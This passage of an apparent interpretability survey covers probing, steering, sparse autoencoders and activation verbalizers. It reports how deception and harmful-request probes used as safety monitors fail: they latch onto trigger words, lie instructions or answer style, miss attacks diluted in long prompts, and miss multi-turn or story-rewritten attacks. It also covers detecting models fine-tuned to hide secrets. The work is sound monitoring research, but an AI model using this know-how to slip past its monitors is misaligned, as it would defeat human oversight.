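The direct test of use is to remove the property from the activations and see whether the output changes. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, did this with a procedure called iterative nullspace projection (INLP). It fits a linear probe, deletes the probe's direction from every activation, fits a new probe to what remains, and continues until no probe does better than guessing the commonest label. If w has length 1, deleting its direction means replacing h with

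h′ = h − (w·h)w

They applied this to the last layer of BERT, a language model that predicts words from their context, and measured how often it still predicted the right word. BERT was right 94% of the time before they removed anything, with the word itself visible in the input. As a control, they deleted the same number of random directions.

| Property | Probe accuracy | Word accuracy after removing the property | After removing random directions |
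|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 76.0% | 7.1% | 12.3% |
| Part of speech, 45 tags | 89.5% | 12.3% | 56.5% |
| Part of speech, 12 tags | 92.3% | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Type of name | 93.5% | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% | 94.2% | 93.8% |
| End of a phrase | 83.1% | 94.3% | 93.9% |

Probes found phrase boundaries fairly well, but removing the boundary information did not harm the model's performance. Across the six properties, probe accuracy did not correlate significantly with the damage from removal, though six is a small number for a correlation. The result also applies only to the last step of the computation, and Elazar and colleagues suggest that BERT may use phrase boundaries in earlier layers.

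The large drops at the top of the table are harder to interpret. Removing grammatical relations meant deleting 738 directions from activations with only 768 coordinates, which left little information of any kind. *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer, 2025) repeated the experiment for the first three properties. In that run, removing grammatical relations with INLP reduced word accuracy to 8.7%, but deleting random directions reduced it to 4.7%, so the drop isn't evidence that BERT uses grammatical relations. The 45-tag version of part of speech also failed this comparison with random deletion.

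They then tried two methods that remove less from the activations. Mean projection deletes one direction per label, based on the average activation for that label, and LEACE removes all linearly readable information about the property while changing the activations as little as possible. Removing grammatical relations reduced word accuracy to 79.5% with mean projection and 86.8% with LEACE, while the matching random deletions left it at about 94%. BERT does seem to use grammatical relations, but removing them lowers accuracy by between 7 and 15 percentage points, far less than the 87 that the original experiment suggested.

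### Why removal can damage other information

Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022), in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, identified a problem that counting directions does not solve. If the property is correlated with something else in the probe's training data, the probe may use both, even when the property alone would give perfect accuracy.

In the review model, for example, suppose the formal reviews in the training data are all favourable, with activation (0.75, 1), and the informal ones are all unfavourable, with activation (−0.75, −1). The second coordinate separates them perfectly, with a gap of 2. But the gap is 2.5 along w = (0.6, 0.8), the direction of the line joining the two points, so a classifier that maximises the gap will use w.

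Now take a new review with activation (0.5, 1), which the model calls favourable. Here w·h = 0.3 + 0.8 = 1.1, so deleting the probe's direction gives

(0.5, 1) − 1.1 × (0.6, 0.8) = (−0.16, 0.12)

The first coordinate becomes negative and the output switches to "unfavourable". A researcher would wrongly conclude that the model uses formality.

Kumar and colleagues proved, under simplifying assumptions, that this can happen, then tested it on classifiers they had trained not to use the property being removed. One classifier judged whether two sentences contradict each other, and the property was the presence of negation words such as "nobody". INLP should not have affected this classifier, but it reduced it to random guessing at every level of correlation they tried except zero. They recommend first testing any removal method on a classifier that doesn't use the property, to see whether the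 method harms it.

Mean projection and LEACE delete less, but they can also delete correlated information. In the review example, the difference between the two averages also points along (0.6, 0.8). If formality and favourable opinion always occur together in the data, no method that uses only the labels can separate them. Balancing the data so that formal reviews are as often unfavourable as favourable removes this correlation, but the researcher has to think of the correlation first.

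Removal can also fail in the opposite way, by leaving information the model can still use. *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?* (2024) therefore judges removal methods both by how completely they remove the property and by how well they preserve everything else. *A Mechanistic Interpretability Study of an Astronomy Foundation Model* (2026) gives an example of incomplete removal. LEACE erased a measure of an object's spatial extent at one layer, and the share of its variance that a probe could explain fell from 90% to zero. One attention step later, a probe could read the property almost as easily as before the removal, because the model could reconstruct it from what remained. If the model's output stayed the same after such a removal, that would not show that the model doesn't use the property.

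Recent work on larger models removes smaller parts of the activations. *Decodability is Not Causality* (Tiwari, Davis and colleagues, 2026) tests a truth probe for Gemma-2-9B, using a sparse autoencoder to split the activations into features. The model was told to answer deceptively when judging factual statements. Removing the 16 features most closely aligned with the probe's direction switched only 6.1% of its answers between "True" and "False". Removing features that ranked high on both alignment with the probe and estimated effect on the output switched 13% to 27%, depending on how many were removed. Removing random features switched 1%.

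Features chosen for their effect on the output naturally have a larger effect. The low figure for the probe's own top features is more informative, but it is low partly because they were ranked by direction alone, ignoring how active each feature is. When the ranking took activity into account, the top features switched 17.6% of answers. When Tiwari and colleagues selected features on half of the data and tested them on the other half, the gap between shared features and features that only the probe favoured narrowed to 12.2% against 8.5%. The probe's weights therefore give some information about what drives this model's answers, but not much.

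### Steering along the probe's direction

Researchers can also steer a model by replacing an activation h with h + aw, where w is the direction added and a sets its strength. They then check whether the output changes as expected. If adding the "true" direction makes a model favour true answers, the model evidently responds to that direction.

The direction that detects a property best may be a poor one for steering. Suppose one coordinate of an activation is the property plus the length of the text, another is the length alone, and length is unrelated to the property. The best probe subtracts the second coordinate from the first, w = (1, −1), to cancel the effect of length. But pushing the activation along w also changes the length coordinate. The difference between the average activations of texts with and without the property points along (1, 0), so pushing along it leaves the length coordinate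 unchanged.

Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, studied the range between these two choices in LLaMA-3.1-8B, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-3-12B. They computed directions proportional to

(Σ + λI)⁻¹ Δμ

where Δμ is the difference between the class averages, Σ describes how activations vary within each class, and I is the identity matrix. A small λ corrects for that variation, as the subtraction of length does, and a very large λ leaves just Δμ. To keep the comparison fair, they set the strength of each push so that it disturbed the model's predictions on unrelated text by the same amount.

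Directions with a fairly small λ were the best probes, with AUROCs between 0.96 and 0.98. But for truthfulness, they steered only 21% to 64% as strongly as Δμ. For sentiment, the best probe steered about as well as Δμ, and a direction between the two steered better than either. These directions come from a formula, and Sadeghi and Becker do not claim that their results apply to probes trained in the usual way.

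Steering along the difference between averages does not guarantee control either. *Perfect Detection, Failed Control*, a preprint from the company Alomana (Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues, 2026), tested Gemma 2-2B with questions about invented things, such as the capital of Norlandia. From the fifth layer on, a probe distinguished invented things from real ones with an AUROC of 1.000. Yet steering along the difference between the averages made the model refuse less often and fabricate more. For another behaviour, wrapping output in code-formatting marks, a single direction detected the marks and, when added, eliminated them in every test query.

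Some papers measure the angle between the directions that probes find and the directions that steer the model. *Spillover-Aware Multi-Value Steering for Pluralistic LLM Alignment* (2026) found that probe directions in Llama-3.1-8B were almost perpendicular to steering directions, no closer than random ones would be. But Galeone and colleagues found similar angles for behaviours they could steer and for those they could not, so the angle alone does not show whether the model uses what the probe reads. Testing that requires pushing the model along the probe direction and checking whether its behaviour changes.

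A push may fail because it used the wrong direction, even if the model uses the property, and it may succeed even if the model doesn't use the property on ordinary inputs. Suppose the review model had a rule that outputs "unfavourable" whenever the formality coordinate exceeds 5. Real reviews only produce coordinates of 1 or −1, so the rule never applies to them, but a push of 10 would trigger it. Steering is more convincing when the push stays within the range that real inputs produce and when removing the same direction has the opposite effect.

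### What a probe is good for

Probes can narrow the search for a mechanism. *Interpretable Cross-Lingual Alignment in Small Language Models* (2026) uses them to find candidate directions, then steers along those directions to test whether they affect behaviour. It treats readability as necessary but not sufficient for a causal role. However, a failed linear probe does not rule out a causal role, because a model can store and use a property in a form that no weighted sum of its activations reveals.

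Sometimes it matters that a model contains information, whether or not the model uses it. For example, developers use "unlearning" methods to make a model forget private or dangerous material. *Do LLMs Really Forget?* (2026) trained decoders on the activations of models treated this way and recovered much of the supposedly forgotten information, which the models no longer produced themselves. Anyone with access to the activations might do the same.

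In practice, probes are most commonly used as classifiers that need little compute. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) describes how probes have developed from a diagnostic technique into safety monitors for misuse or deceptive intent. Running a second language model over every conversation takes a lot of compute, while a linear probe on an activation with 4,096 coordinates needs 4,096 multiplications and a sum, using numbers the target model has already computed.

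A monitor of this kind can be useful without any claim about mechanism, as long as it is accurate. The formality probe would be a good detector of formal reviews even though the review model doesn't use formality. But the monitor has to be accurate on the inputs it will receive in use, and a probe that relies on a correlated property can fail when the data change. It also has to be accurate enough for the job. If one request in 10,000 is harmful, a probe that catches 99% of harmful requests and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones will raise about a hundred false alarms for every harmful request it catches. Developers can still use such a probe to choose which conversations to send to a slower, more careful classifier.

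## What is lost when explanations are built from low-level features?

A probe named for a high-level concept, such as harmful requests, may not respond to harm. It responds to whatever separates the two sets of examples it was trained on, which may be a single word. More varied training data can fix this, but it doesn't fix another problem with explanations built from low-level features. Even when every feature on a list is labelled correctly, the reader may still not know why the model gave its answer.

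### A word that stands in for harm

Suppose 95% of the harmful prompts in a training set contain the word "hack", and 5% of the harmless ones do. A detector that flags every prompt with this word is right about 95% of each class. If p is the share of harmful prompts with the word, q is the share of harmless ones, and the classes are equally large, then

accuracy = ½p + ½(1 − q)

| Harmful prompts with the word | Harmless prompts with the word | Accuracy |
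|---|---|---|
| 95% | 5% | 95% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 5% | 95% | 5% |

The last row could describe a service where attackers use euphemisms and security students write plainly. Testing the detector on unseen prompts from the original collection would not reveal the problem, because the word is just as informative in those prompts.

Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *False Sense of Security*, found that probes for harmful requests can behave much like this detector. They trained probes on the last token's activation in seven Gemma, Llama and Qwen models, using harmless prompts from the Alpaca collection and harmful ones from either BeaverTailsEval or ForbiddenQuestions. The probes were at least 98.8% accurate on held-out prompts from the same collections, but between 0% and 43.4% accurate on two other collections of harmful requests, HarmBench and AdvBench.

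These two collections contain only harmful prompts, so a probe that labeled everything harmless would score 0%. A badly placed threshold could therefore explain some of the drop, but not all of it. One probe for Gemma-3-27B caught none of the HarmBench prompts but flagged about 10% of the ordinary instructions in a harmless collection called Dolly, so it scored those instructions as more harmful than every HarmBench prompt.

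To find out what the probes were using, Wang and colleagues first trained a classifier that only counts words and short phrases. It usually exceeded 95% accuracy on familiar collections, so a high score there does not require understanding harm. They then had GPT-4o replace the dangerous words in harmful prompts while keeping the sentence structure, turning "How to make a bomb" into "How to make a bread". The probes still flagged 63% to 92% of the resulting harmless prompts. They also flagged 40% to 80% of a set of harmless questions with alarming vocabulary, such as "How to kill a Python process".

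After GPT-4o reworded the harmless bread-type prompts, the probes flagged at most 17% of them. Wang and colleagues conclude that the probes had relied on the phrasing of instructions. This step in their argument is weaker than the others, because the same kind of probe also classifies most unfamiliar harmful prompts as harmless. Rewording the harmful prompts too would have shown whether the probes could still distinguish them from the harmless ones.

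The models themselves could identify harmful prompts. When asked directly, three of them correctly classified between 96.5% and 99.8% of the prompts in AdvBench and HarmBench. The probes, however, had learned an easier way to separate their training examples.

### Lie detectors that respond to instructions

Researchers often collect training data for a lie detector by asking a model the same questions twice, once with an instruction to be honest and once with an instruction to lie. Kumar (2026), in *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs*, did this with four Gemma 3 models, and the resulting probes reached AUROCs of at least 0.998. But in 29% to 41% of the supposedly deceptive examples, the model appeared to have answered correctly despite being told to lie. In the two models where Kumar checked, the probe detected these examples as reliably as the real lies. The probe was evidently responding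 to the instruction to lie, or to the state this instruction puts the model in, rather than to whether the answer was false.

Kumar then told the models to answer in various styles, such as a pirate's or a robot's. The average AUROC for the 27-billion-parameter model fell to 0.485, about the same as guessing. A new probe, trained on examples in four of the styles, scored 0.983 on the other four. Most of this recovery seems to come from a change of layer rather than from the varied training data, which Kumar credits. The second experiment read activations from layer 34 instead of layer 27, and at layer 34 even a probe trained without the extra styles scored 0.921 on the same four. The change of layer therefore accounts for a gain of about 0.44, and the varied data for about 0.06.

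Varying the style also leaves other cues in place. A probe trained on the 27-billion-parameter model's instructed lies scored 0.147 on a different dataset, in which the model's answers contradict its estimated beliefs. A score this far below 0.5 means the probe ranks the examples backwards, as in the last row of the "hack" table.

*Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026) looked for specific cues behind such reversals. Models answered factual questions in the role of someone with false beliefs, such as a flat-earther or a medieval physician. Most earlier lie detectors separated these false answers from a normal assistant's true ones, with AUROCs between 0.86 and 0.94 on Llama 3.3 70B. But only the false answers came with a role-play instruction, so a probe could succeed by detecting the instruction. When both kinds of answer followed the same instruction,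 one probe's AUROC fell from 0.862 to 0.438 and another's from 0.901 to 0.328, though a third's barely changed.

Another test separates truth from obedience to instructions. The model has to add 7 and 6 and give the answer in square brackets. The correct answer is written as "(13)", which breaks the instruction, and the incorrect one as "[11]", which follows it. All but one of the earlier probes scored below 0.4 on this test, so they tended to rate the incorrect answer as more truthful. The exception scored 0.956, but only because its direction was reversed; it scored 0.196 on the original role-play answers.

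Von Klinski and colleagues trained a new linear probe on simple facts and on questions where the system prompt calls for the wrong answer. Its score of 1.000 on the brackets test is unsurprising, since its training data separate truth from obedience. Its score of 0.976 on the role-play answers with a shared instruction is better evidence, because its training data included no such roles. Probes may still rely on cues that nobody has identified. On Gemma 4, one of the earlier probes passed all three tests for specific cues almost perfectly but scored only 0.171 on the role-play answers.

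Other results show that a probe's accuracy depends heavily on how similar the test data is to the training data. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) trained five probes on examples in which only the system prompt distinguishes honesty from deception. Four scored above 0.95 on a new dataset with the same design. On another dataset, where the deception is in the content of the answer, the best scored 0.706. A probe by Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2025) reached 0.964 on this harder dataset using the larger Llama-3.3-70B, and *Probing and Steering* suggests that model size may explain the gap. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026), probes trained on any one of five kinds of truth worked on the other four, but did poorly on lies told to please the user.

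### Probes that hold up in long conversations

A probe can also fail on new data without relying on a misleading cue. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* tested detectors of requests for help with cyberattacks. The simplest detector, which scores every token with a linear probe and averages the scores, missed 13.7% of these requests in short prompts but 99.1% in very long prompts, many of which were close to a million tokens.

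Averaging is the likely cause. Suppose an attack takes up 100 tokens, each scoring 10, and the prompt contains 900,000 other tokens that each score −1. The average is

(100 × 10 − 900,000) / 900,100 ≈ −0.999

so the attack hardly affects the result. The researchers' selected probe computes a weighted average within each window of ten tokens and takes the highest. It missed 8.6% of short attacks and 3.0% of long ones, although its training data contained only short prompts. It wrongly flagged 1.2% of the harmless long prompts.

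The selected probe still missed 26% of attacks that developed over several turns and 42% of attacks that another model had rewritten as stories. Gemini 2.5 Flash, used as a classifier, missed 14% and 21% respectively, at over 10,000 times the cost. Google has deployed probes based on this work, so a probe can be good enough to use in a service despite these weaknesses.

The most successful repairs began when researchers worked out why a probe was failing. They had to notice that averaging hid the attack from the long-prompt probe, and to suspect that the lie detector was detecting obedience rather than lying. A method that finds a model's features without labelled examples might reveal such cues before they cause trouble, which is one attraction of sparse autoencoders.

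### How a sparse autoencoder learns its features

An SAE first turns an activation x into a longer list z, most of whose entries are zero, and then tries to rebuild x from that list. Its standard form, which *Beyond Black Boxes* (2025) applies to a network trained on brain recordings, is

z = ReLU(W_enc(x − b_pre) + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec z + b_pre

The matrices W_enc and W_dec and the lists b_pre and b_enc are the SAE's own weights. Each column of W_dec is a direction in activation space, and the entry zᵢ determines how much of direction i goes into the reconstruction x̂. People call these directions, or the entries that measure them, features. A common training loss is

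L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ zᵢ

The first term penalises reconstruction errors, and the second penalises using many or large entries. The number λ sets the balance between them. Designers usually fix the length of each direction at 1, since the SAE could otherwise reduce the penalty by using longer directions and smaller entries. The version in *Beyond Black Boxes*, called TopK, omits the second term and keeps only the k largest entries.

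The loss contains no term for meaning, abstraction or effect on the model's output. To see what this can leave out, take a direction perpendicular to all the others, and let a be the amount of it in the activation. The best entry z minimises

(a − z)² + λz

Setting the derivative to zero gives z = a − λ/2, or z = 0 if a is smaller than λ/2. The penalty therefore shrinks every entry a little and removes the weakest ones.

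The review model outputs "favourable" whenever the first coordinate of its activation is above zero. If λ is 0.1 and the SAE's two directions are the two coordinates, then the best entries for a review with activation (0.04, 1) are 0 and 0.95, so the reconstruction is (0, 0.95). The squared error is 0.0041, only 0.4% of the squared length of the activation. But the reconstruction's first coordinate is not above zero, so the model would output "unfavourable" instead of "favourable".

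Even a small reconstruction error can contain the information that decides the output. Researchers can add the error back to the reconstruction, which restores the original output exactly but leaves part of the computation without a label. Gao and colleagues count this among the basic limits of post-hoc tools, because the sparse autoencoder only approximates the activations.

### How the features get their labels

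Training produces directions without names. Researchers usually name one by running the target model on a large body of text, collecting the passages where the feature is most active, and asking a language model what they have in common, as described in *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions* (Feldhus and Kopf, 2025). The label might be "legal clauses" or "references to the 1980s".

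Researchers can score a feature's label by giving it to a second language model, which uses it to predict the feature's activation on each token of some new text. The score is the correlation between the predicted and real activations. Bills and colleagues (2023) introduced the method for single neurons in GPT-2 XL, where only about 1,000 of 307,200 labels scored 0.8 or more. Researchers turned to SAEs because neurons often respond to several unrelated things. Feldhus and Kopf point out that a high score may partly reflect the predicting model's skill at matching patterns.

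Labelling a feature from the passages that activate it most strongly favours labels about single words. *Self-explaining SAE features* (Kharlapenko, neverix and colleagues, 2024) describes a feature in Gemma 2B that is most active on the word "compile" and weakly active on some synonyms. Such a feature might be active 200 times on "compile", with strengths of 8 to 10, and 1,000 times on related words, with strengths of 2 to 4. The 20 strongest passages would then all contain "compile", even though five in six activations occur on other words. A language model given only those passages would produce a word-level label, and if the scoring also used only the strongest passages, the label would score very well. Sampling passages from the whole range of strengths would reduce this bias.

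Kharlapenko and colleagues instead used a version of Patchscopes. They inserted the feature's direction into Gemma in place of a word and asked for that word's meaning. For the "compile" feature, this produced the broader meaning. But the method also gave a meaning to a feature that tracks spelling. That feature was active only on words beginning with "Char", and the method produced descriptions such as a gift, apparently from "charity".

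They also examined 100 features for which another model had judged the two methods' labels to disagree. By a strict standard, the label based on the passages that most strongly activated the feature was the only correct one in 21 cases, and Gemma's own label was the only correct one in 20. GPT-3.5, a weak model, wrote the passage-based labels after seeing only a few passages, so the comparison did not test that method at its best. Still, the examples show that a label's level of abstraction can depend on the labelling method as well as on the feature.

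### Do SAE features reveal what a model has learned?

One test of an SAE is whether classifiers built on its features outperform ordinary probes. In sparse probing, a researcher selects the few features that best separate two classes and trains a small classifier on only those. If the SAE has isolated the right concepts, this classifier should need little data and depend less on accidental cues. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025) ran the comparison on a large collection of datasets and found no consistent advantage for SAE features. Smith and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind also reported negative results, which Feldhus and Kopf summarise as SAEs performing worse than linear probes.

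This counts against using SAEs as detectors when labelled data are available. It is weaker evidence about their value for explanation, because an ordinary probe can use any mixture of directions that raises its score, even one that nobody can interpret. SAEs can also help researchers examine a probe. For example, Tiwari and colleagues used an SAE to break a truth probe into features and test which of them affected the model's answers.

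*Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) raises doubts about the labels themselves. Heap and colleagues trained SAEs on Pythia language models and had Llama-3.1 70B label the features. The automatic scores did not distinguish trained models from random ones.

A network with random weights still carries information about which words are in its input, so an SAE can find a direction in it that is active on "compile", and the label "the word compile" will be correct. Word-level structure can survive in these features just as a picture of a bird can remain visible in the attribution map of a randomised image network. A high labelling score therefore shows that someone can predict when a feature is active, but not that training created the feature or that the model uses it.

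Some SAE features seem to be abstract. Kharlapenko and colleagues display features from Gemma 2B for pairs of opposites, analogies and romantic couples. No single word could account for a feature that responds to opposites in general. These are selected examples, so they do not show how common such features are, and their labels need testing like any others. But they show that SAEs are not restricted to word-level features. A researcher who finds only word-level features may have chosen an early layer, a poor labelling method or a dictionary of the wrong size.

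### From a list of features to an account

Even perfect feature labels may not explain a decision. For an applicant with a steady job and a guarantor, the bank's AND and OR models would have the same list of active features, just as they had the same Shapley values. The list would be correct, but it wouldn't show whether the model requires both conditions or only one.

Testing the features one at a time can be even more misleading. Removing either feature alone doesn't change the OR model's output, because the other is enough, so a researcher who stopped there would conclude that the model uses neither. Removing both reveals the mistake, but 1,000 features have 499,500 pairs, and a decision may depend on larger groups.

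Real models have backups of this kind. Kevin Wang and colleagues (2023) studied how GPT-2 small completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". They traced the answer, "Mary", to a set of attention heads, components that move information between tokens. Some heads detect that "John" occurs twice, others suppress the repeated name, and "name mover" heads copy the other name to the output. The set also includes backup name movers, which take over when researchers disable the main ones.

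That work produced a real explanation, roughly "find the repeated name and output the other name", but people had to work out what each group of heads did and put the steps together. The case was also unusually simple, with a short sentence, a small model and a single correct word.

Attribution graphs apply the same idea to learned features. Each node is a feature that is active on one particular prompt, and each link is an estimate of how much one feature contributed to another. In the simplest case, feature s writes its direction d_s into the model's activations, and a later feature t reads them along a direction e_t. The contribution of s to t is then

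z_s × (d_s · e_t)

If feature s has an activation z_s of 4, and the dot product of the two features' directions is 0.5, then s adds 2 to the input of feature t. Tracing the strongest of these links back from the output gives a set of paths through the network.

The full graph is far too large to read. For a prompt of 20 tokens, in a model with 26 layers and 50 active features at each point, it would have 26,000 nodes. Researchers therefore discard weak links and features with little effect on the output, and every cut loses some information. If the remaining links carry 90% of the input to each feature, a path traced back ten steps accounts for 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%, of the influence at that depth. Reconstruction errors are added to the graph as nodes that have no label and cannot be traced back to earlier features.

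Suppose pruning leaves 200 features and an analyst spends 30 seconds checking each label, which takes 100 minutes in total. The analyst then has to merge features that seem to play the same role, name each group, and describe the route from input to output. The result applies to one prompt, and a slightly different prompt may activate different features.

Feldhus and Kopf report that Marks and colleagues (2025) automated the search for circuits of SAE features, finding one involved in gender bias, but people still supplied the descriptions. Ameisen and colleagues (2025) also relied on manual analysis to interpret their circuits. Describing arbitrary circuits in words without human help was still unsolved at the time of the survey. Gao and colleagues (2026) make a similar criticism of causal interventions in general. These give good evidence about individual components, but the findings are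 hard to combine into a coherent account of the model's behaviour.

Merging features into concepts makes a graph readable, but each concept's name is a new claim that can be wrong. An analyst might label a group of features "user wants medical advice" when they respond only to drug names. The analyst can check the label by applying Madsen and colleagues' faithfulness test to the whole group. Good prompts to try would be a request for medical advice that mentions no drug and a chemistry question that mentions several.

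## How do language models describe another model's activations?

An analyst who groups features into concepts has to name each group. A verbalizer is a language model that writes the description instead, which can range from "a country in Europe" to "the user is probably not a native speaker". The first verbalizers were ordinary language models with no extra training. Researchers later trained verbalizers to answer questions with known answers, and more recently to write descriptions from which another model can rebuild the activation.

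### Inserting an activation into a prompt

Ghandeharioun, Caciularu and colleagues (2024), in *Patchscopes*, rely on a language model's ability to continue a text. One of their experiments works as follows:

1. Run the target model on a sentence that mentions the United States, and copy the activation of the token "States" at one layer.
2. Write a second prompt with a placeholder, "The largest city in x".
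3. Run the model on the second prompt, but at a chosen layer replace the activation of "x" with the copied one.
4. Let the model continue the text, and look for "New York City" in the continuation.

The second run has no access to the original sentence, so anything specific to that sentence must come from the copied activation. But general knowledge may come from the layers after the insertion, which could supply the city even if the activation contains only "United States". Ghandeharioun and colleagues therefore claim only that the rest of the computation can decode the information from the activation, not that the activation stores all of it.

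The method can show how a model's interpretation of a name changes from layer to layer. In one experiment, Vicuna 13B was given the name "Diana, Princess of Wales", and the last token's activation at each early layer was copied into a prompt that asks for a description.

| Layer | Description, shortened |
|---|---|
| 1–2 | A country in the United Kingdom |
| 3 | A country in Europe |
| 4 | A title held by queens |
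| 5 | The title of the Prince of Wales's wife |
| 6 | Diana, first wife of Prince Charles |

The activation of "Wales" seems to incorporate information from the earlier words layer by layer. A probe could have shown this only if someone had thought of all five descriptions in advance and trained it on them.

Ghandeharioun and colleagues also compared Patchscopes with linear probes on 12 tasks using GPT-J, such as finding a company's chief executive from the activation of its name. Patchscopes did significantly better on six tasks and worse on one. On the chief executive task, it scored 47.8% and the probe 5.0%. But the scoring favoured Patchscopes, because its answer counted as correct if it appeared anywhere in the first 20 tokens for at least one insertion layer, while the probe had a single guess. Half of the tasks also had fewer than 40 examples, which is very few for training a probe.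 The comparison mainly shows the advantage of needing no labelled data.

Chen, Vondrick and Mao (2024), in *SelfIE*, independently developed a similar method, which inserts the activation into a prompt that asks the model to repeat or summarise a message. A language model tends to go on writing after it has reported what was there. If the description is "Mount Everest is a popular tourist attraction", the activation may have contained only "Mount Everest". Chen and colleagues therefore give each word a relevancy score:

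relevancy = P(word | activation inserted) − P(word | no activation inserted)

Both probabilities take the preceding words of the description as given. If "Everest" has a probability of 0.90 with the activation and 0.01 without it, its score is 0.89. Once the model has written "Mount Everest is a popular tourist", the word "attraction" might have a probability of 0.80 with the activation and 0.79 without it, so its score is only 0.01.

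Researchers tested SelfIE on LLaMA-2-70B-Chat by giving the model descriptions of events in a text-based game, then having it choose between two possible states of an object. It chose correctly 60% to 80% of the time, about as often as a linear probe trained on 100 examples. Guessing would be right half the time, so the low end of that range is only a small improvement over chance.

### Training on questions with known answers

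An activation from the middle of a network is unlike anything a language model normally receives near its input, so an untrained verbalizer can easily misread it. *LatentQA* (Pan, Chen and Steinhardt, 2024) addresses this by training the verbalizer. As *Understanding AI from the Inside* describes, a commercial language model writes "control prompts" that give the target a property, along with questions and answers about that property. For example, a control prompt tells an assistant to talk like a pirate, and the question is "What is the assistant's tone?" The verbalizer receives the target's activations and the question, and training adjusts the verbalizer's weights to make the known answer more likely.

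This limits the training data to properties that researchers can set through the context. The answers also record what the prompt told the model to do, which may differ from what the model did. Kumar's deception probes had the same problem, because their labels recorded the instruction to lie even when the model answered correctly.

Karvonen and colleagues used a broader mixture of training tasks. They call the resulting verbalizers activation oracles. The oracles trained on about a million examples of three kinds:

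- 64,000 questions about system prompts, from the LatentQA data
- 336,000 yes-or-no questions from seven classification datasets, such as "Is this statement true?"
- 600,000 passages in which the oracle has to predict the words just before or after the activations it receives

The last task needs no labels, so any collection of text can supply more examples. The oracle's prompt contains a question mark as a placeholder for each activation. If h is the oracle's own activation at a placeholder and v is the target's activation, the oracle continues with

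h′ = h + ‖h‖ × v / ‖v‖

where ‖h‖ is the length of h. This rescales v to the length of h, so the oracle can also accept vectors of unusual size, such as the difference between two activations. Training took 10 GPU-hours for Qwen3-8B and 90 for Llama-3.3-70B.

The main tests used targets that had been fine-tuned to keep a secret, while the oracles had been trained only on activations from the original models. The Taboo models have a secret word that appears nowhere in the prompt. When asked "What is the secret word in this text?", the oracle was right 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier interpretability method. On a test in which the prompt contains an encoded instruction that the model follows but won't reveal, the oracle scored 59% and the best earlier method 52%. On two of the three kinds of secret, the oracles also matched or beat the best methods that use only the target's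 outputs.

The choice of which token's activations to give the verbalizer can matter as much as its training data. A verbalizer trained only on the system prompt questions scored 4.4% on the Taboo test when it received activations from the whole prompt, but 21.6% when it received only the activation at the start of the assistant's reply. An auditor who does not know the secret cannot tell which token works best.

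In another test, Karvonen and colleagues examined whether an oracle could detect harmful fine-tuning. They fine-tuned Qwen3-8B and Gemma-2-9B on risky financial advice, dangerous sports advice or bad medical advice, mixed with an equal amount of ordinary chat. They gave the oracle the difference between the fine-tuned and original models' activations on an innocuous request for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist. GPT-5 then read the oracle's descriptions, questioned both models and guessed what the fine-tuning had been about.

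The guesses averaged 2 on a scale from 1 to 5, as did those from an existing method designed for such differences. A score of 2 means the guess named roughly the right subject, such as finance, but didn't mention anything wrong with the advice. Only one of the six models misbehaved on unrelated questions, so higher scores may have been impossible. The test shows that an oracle can identify the subject of the fine-tuning, but not that it can detect misalignment.

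Karvonen and colleagues report that the oracles often guess wrongly and give an answer even when they have little evidence, because they are not trained to express uncertainty. The question can also influence the answer. An oracle asked whether the model thinks the user is Russian can answer yes just because the question makes this seem likely.

### Natural language autoencoders

A natural language autoencoder (NLA) describes an activation without being asked a question about it. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) likens it to a sparse autoencoder that uses ordinary English instead of a learned dictionary. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues developed the method at Anthropic and applied it to four Claude models in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (2026).

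An NLA consists of two language models. The verbalizer receives an activation h and writes a description z of up to about 500 tokens. The reconstructor reads only z and produces an estimate ĥ of the original activation. Training tries to minimise the average squared error,

L = average of ‖h − ĥ‖²

over activations from a large collection of text, each scaled to length 1. Both models start as copies of the target, but the reconstructor keeps only the layers up to the one that h comes from. After it has read the description, a learned linear map plus a constant turns its activation at the last token into ĥ.

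Training has the following steps:

1. **Warm start.** Claude Opus 4.5 reads passages that break off at random points and summarises the features a language model would use to predict what comes next. The verbalizer learns to produce this summary from the target's activation at the break, and the reconstructor learns to produce the activation from the summary.
2. **Reinforcement learning for the verbalizer.** The verbalizer writes descriptions of new activations, and each description earns a reward of −‖h − ĥ‖². In the versions for open models, it writes several descriptions of each activation. If their errors are 0.5, 0.4 and 0.3, training makes the last more likely and the first less likely.
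3. **Regression for the reconstructor.** The reconstructor takes the same descriptions as inputs and the original activations as the correct answers, and training adjusts its weights to reduce the squared error.

The last two steps run side by side on each batch. The verbalizer needs reinforcement learning because the gradient of the error can't pass through a choice between words. The warm start is necessary because an untrained copy of the target has never received an activation from a deep layer as input, so it writes nonsense.

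Fraser-Taliente and colleagues measure reconstruction by the fraction of variance explained,

FVE = 1 − L / (average of ‖h − h̄‖²)

where h̄ is the average activation. An NLA that ignored its input and always produced h̄ would score 0, and a perfect one would score 1.

| Stage | FVE | Squared error, compared with always guessing h̄ | Typical distance from h, compared with always guessing h̄ |
|---|---|---|---|
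| After the warm start | 0.3–0.4 | 60–70% | 77–84% |
| After full training | 0.6–0.8 | 20–40% | 45–63% |

The last column is the square root of the one before it. Even after full training, the reconstruction is typically about half as far from the real activation as the average activation is. The missing part could matter a great deal, because a small part of an activation can decide the output, as in the review model. An FVE of 0.7 doesn't mean that 70% of the statements in the description are true.

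On tests where the researchers could work out what an activation should contain, the descriptions became more informative during training, but some of the gains were small. The NLA for Claude Opus 4.6 improved only from 83% to 86% on classification questions.

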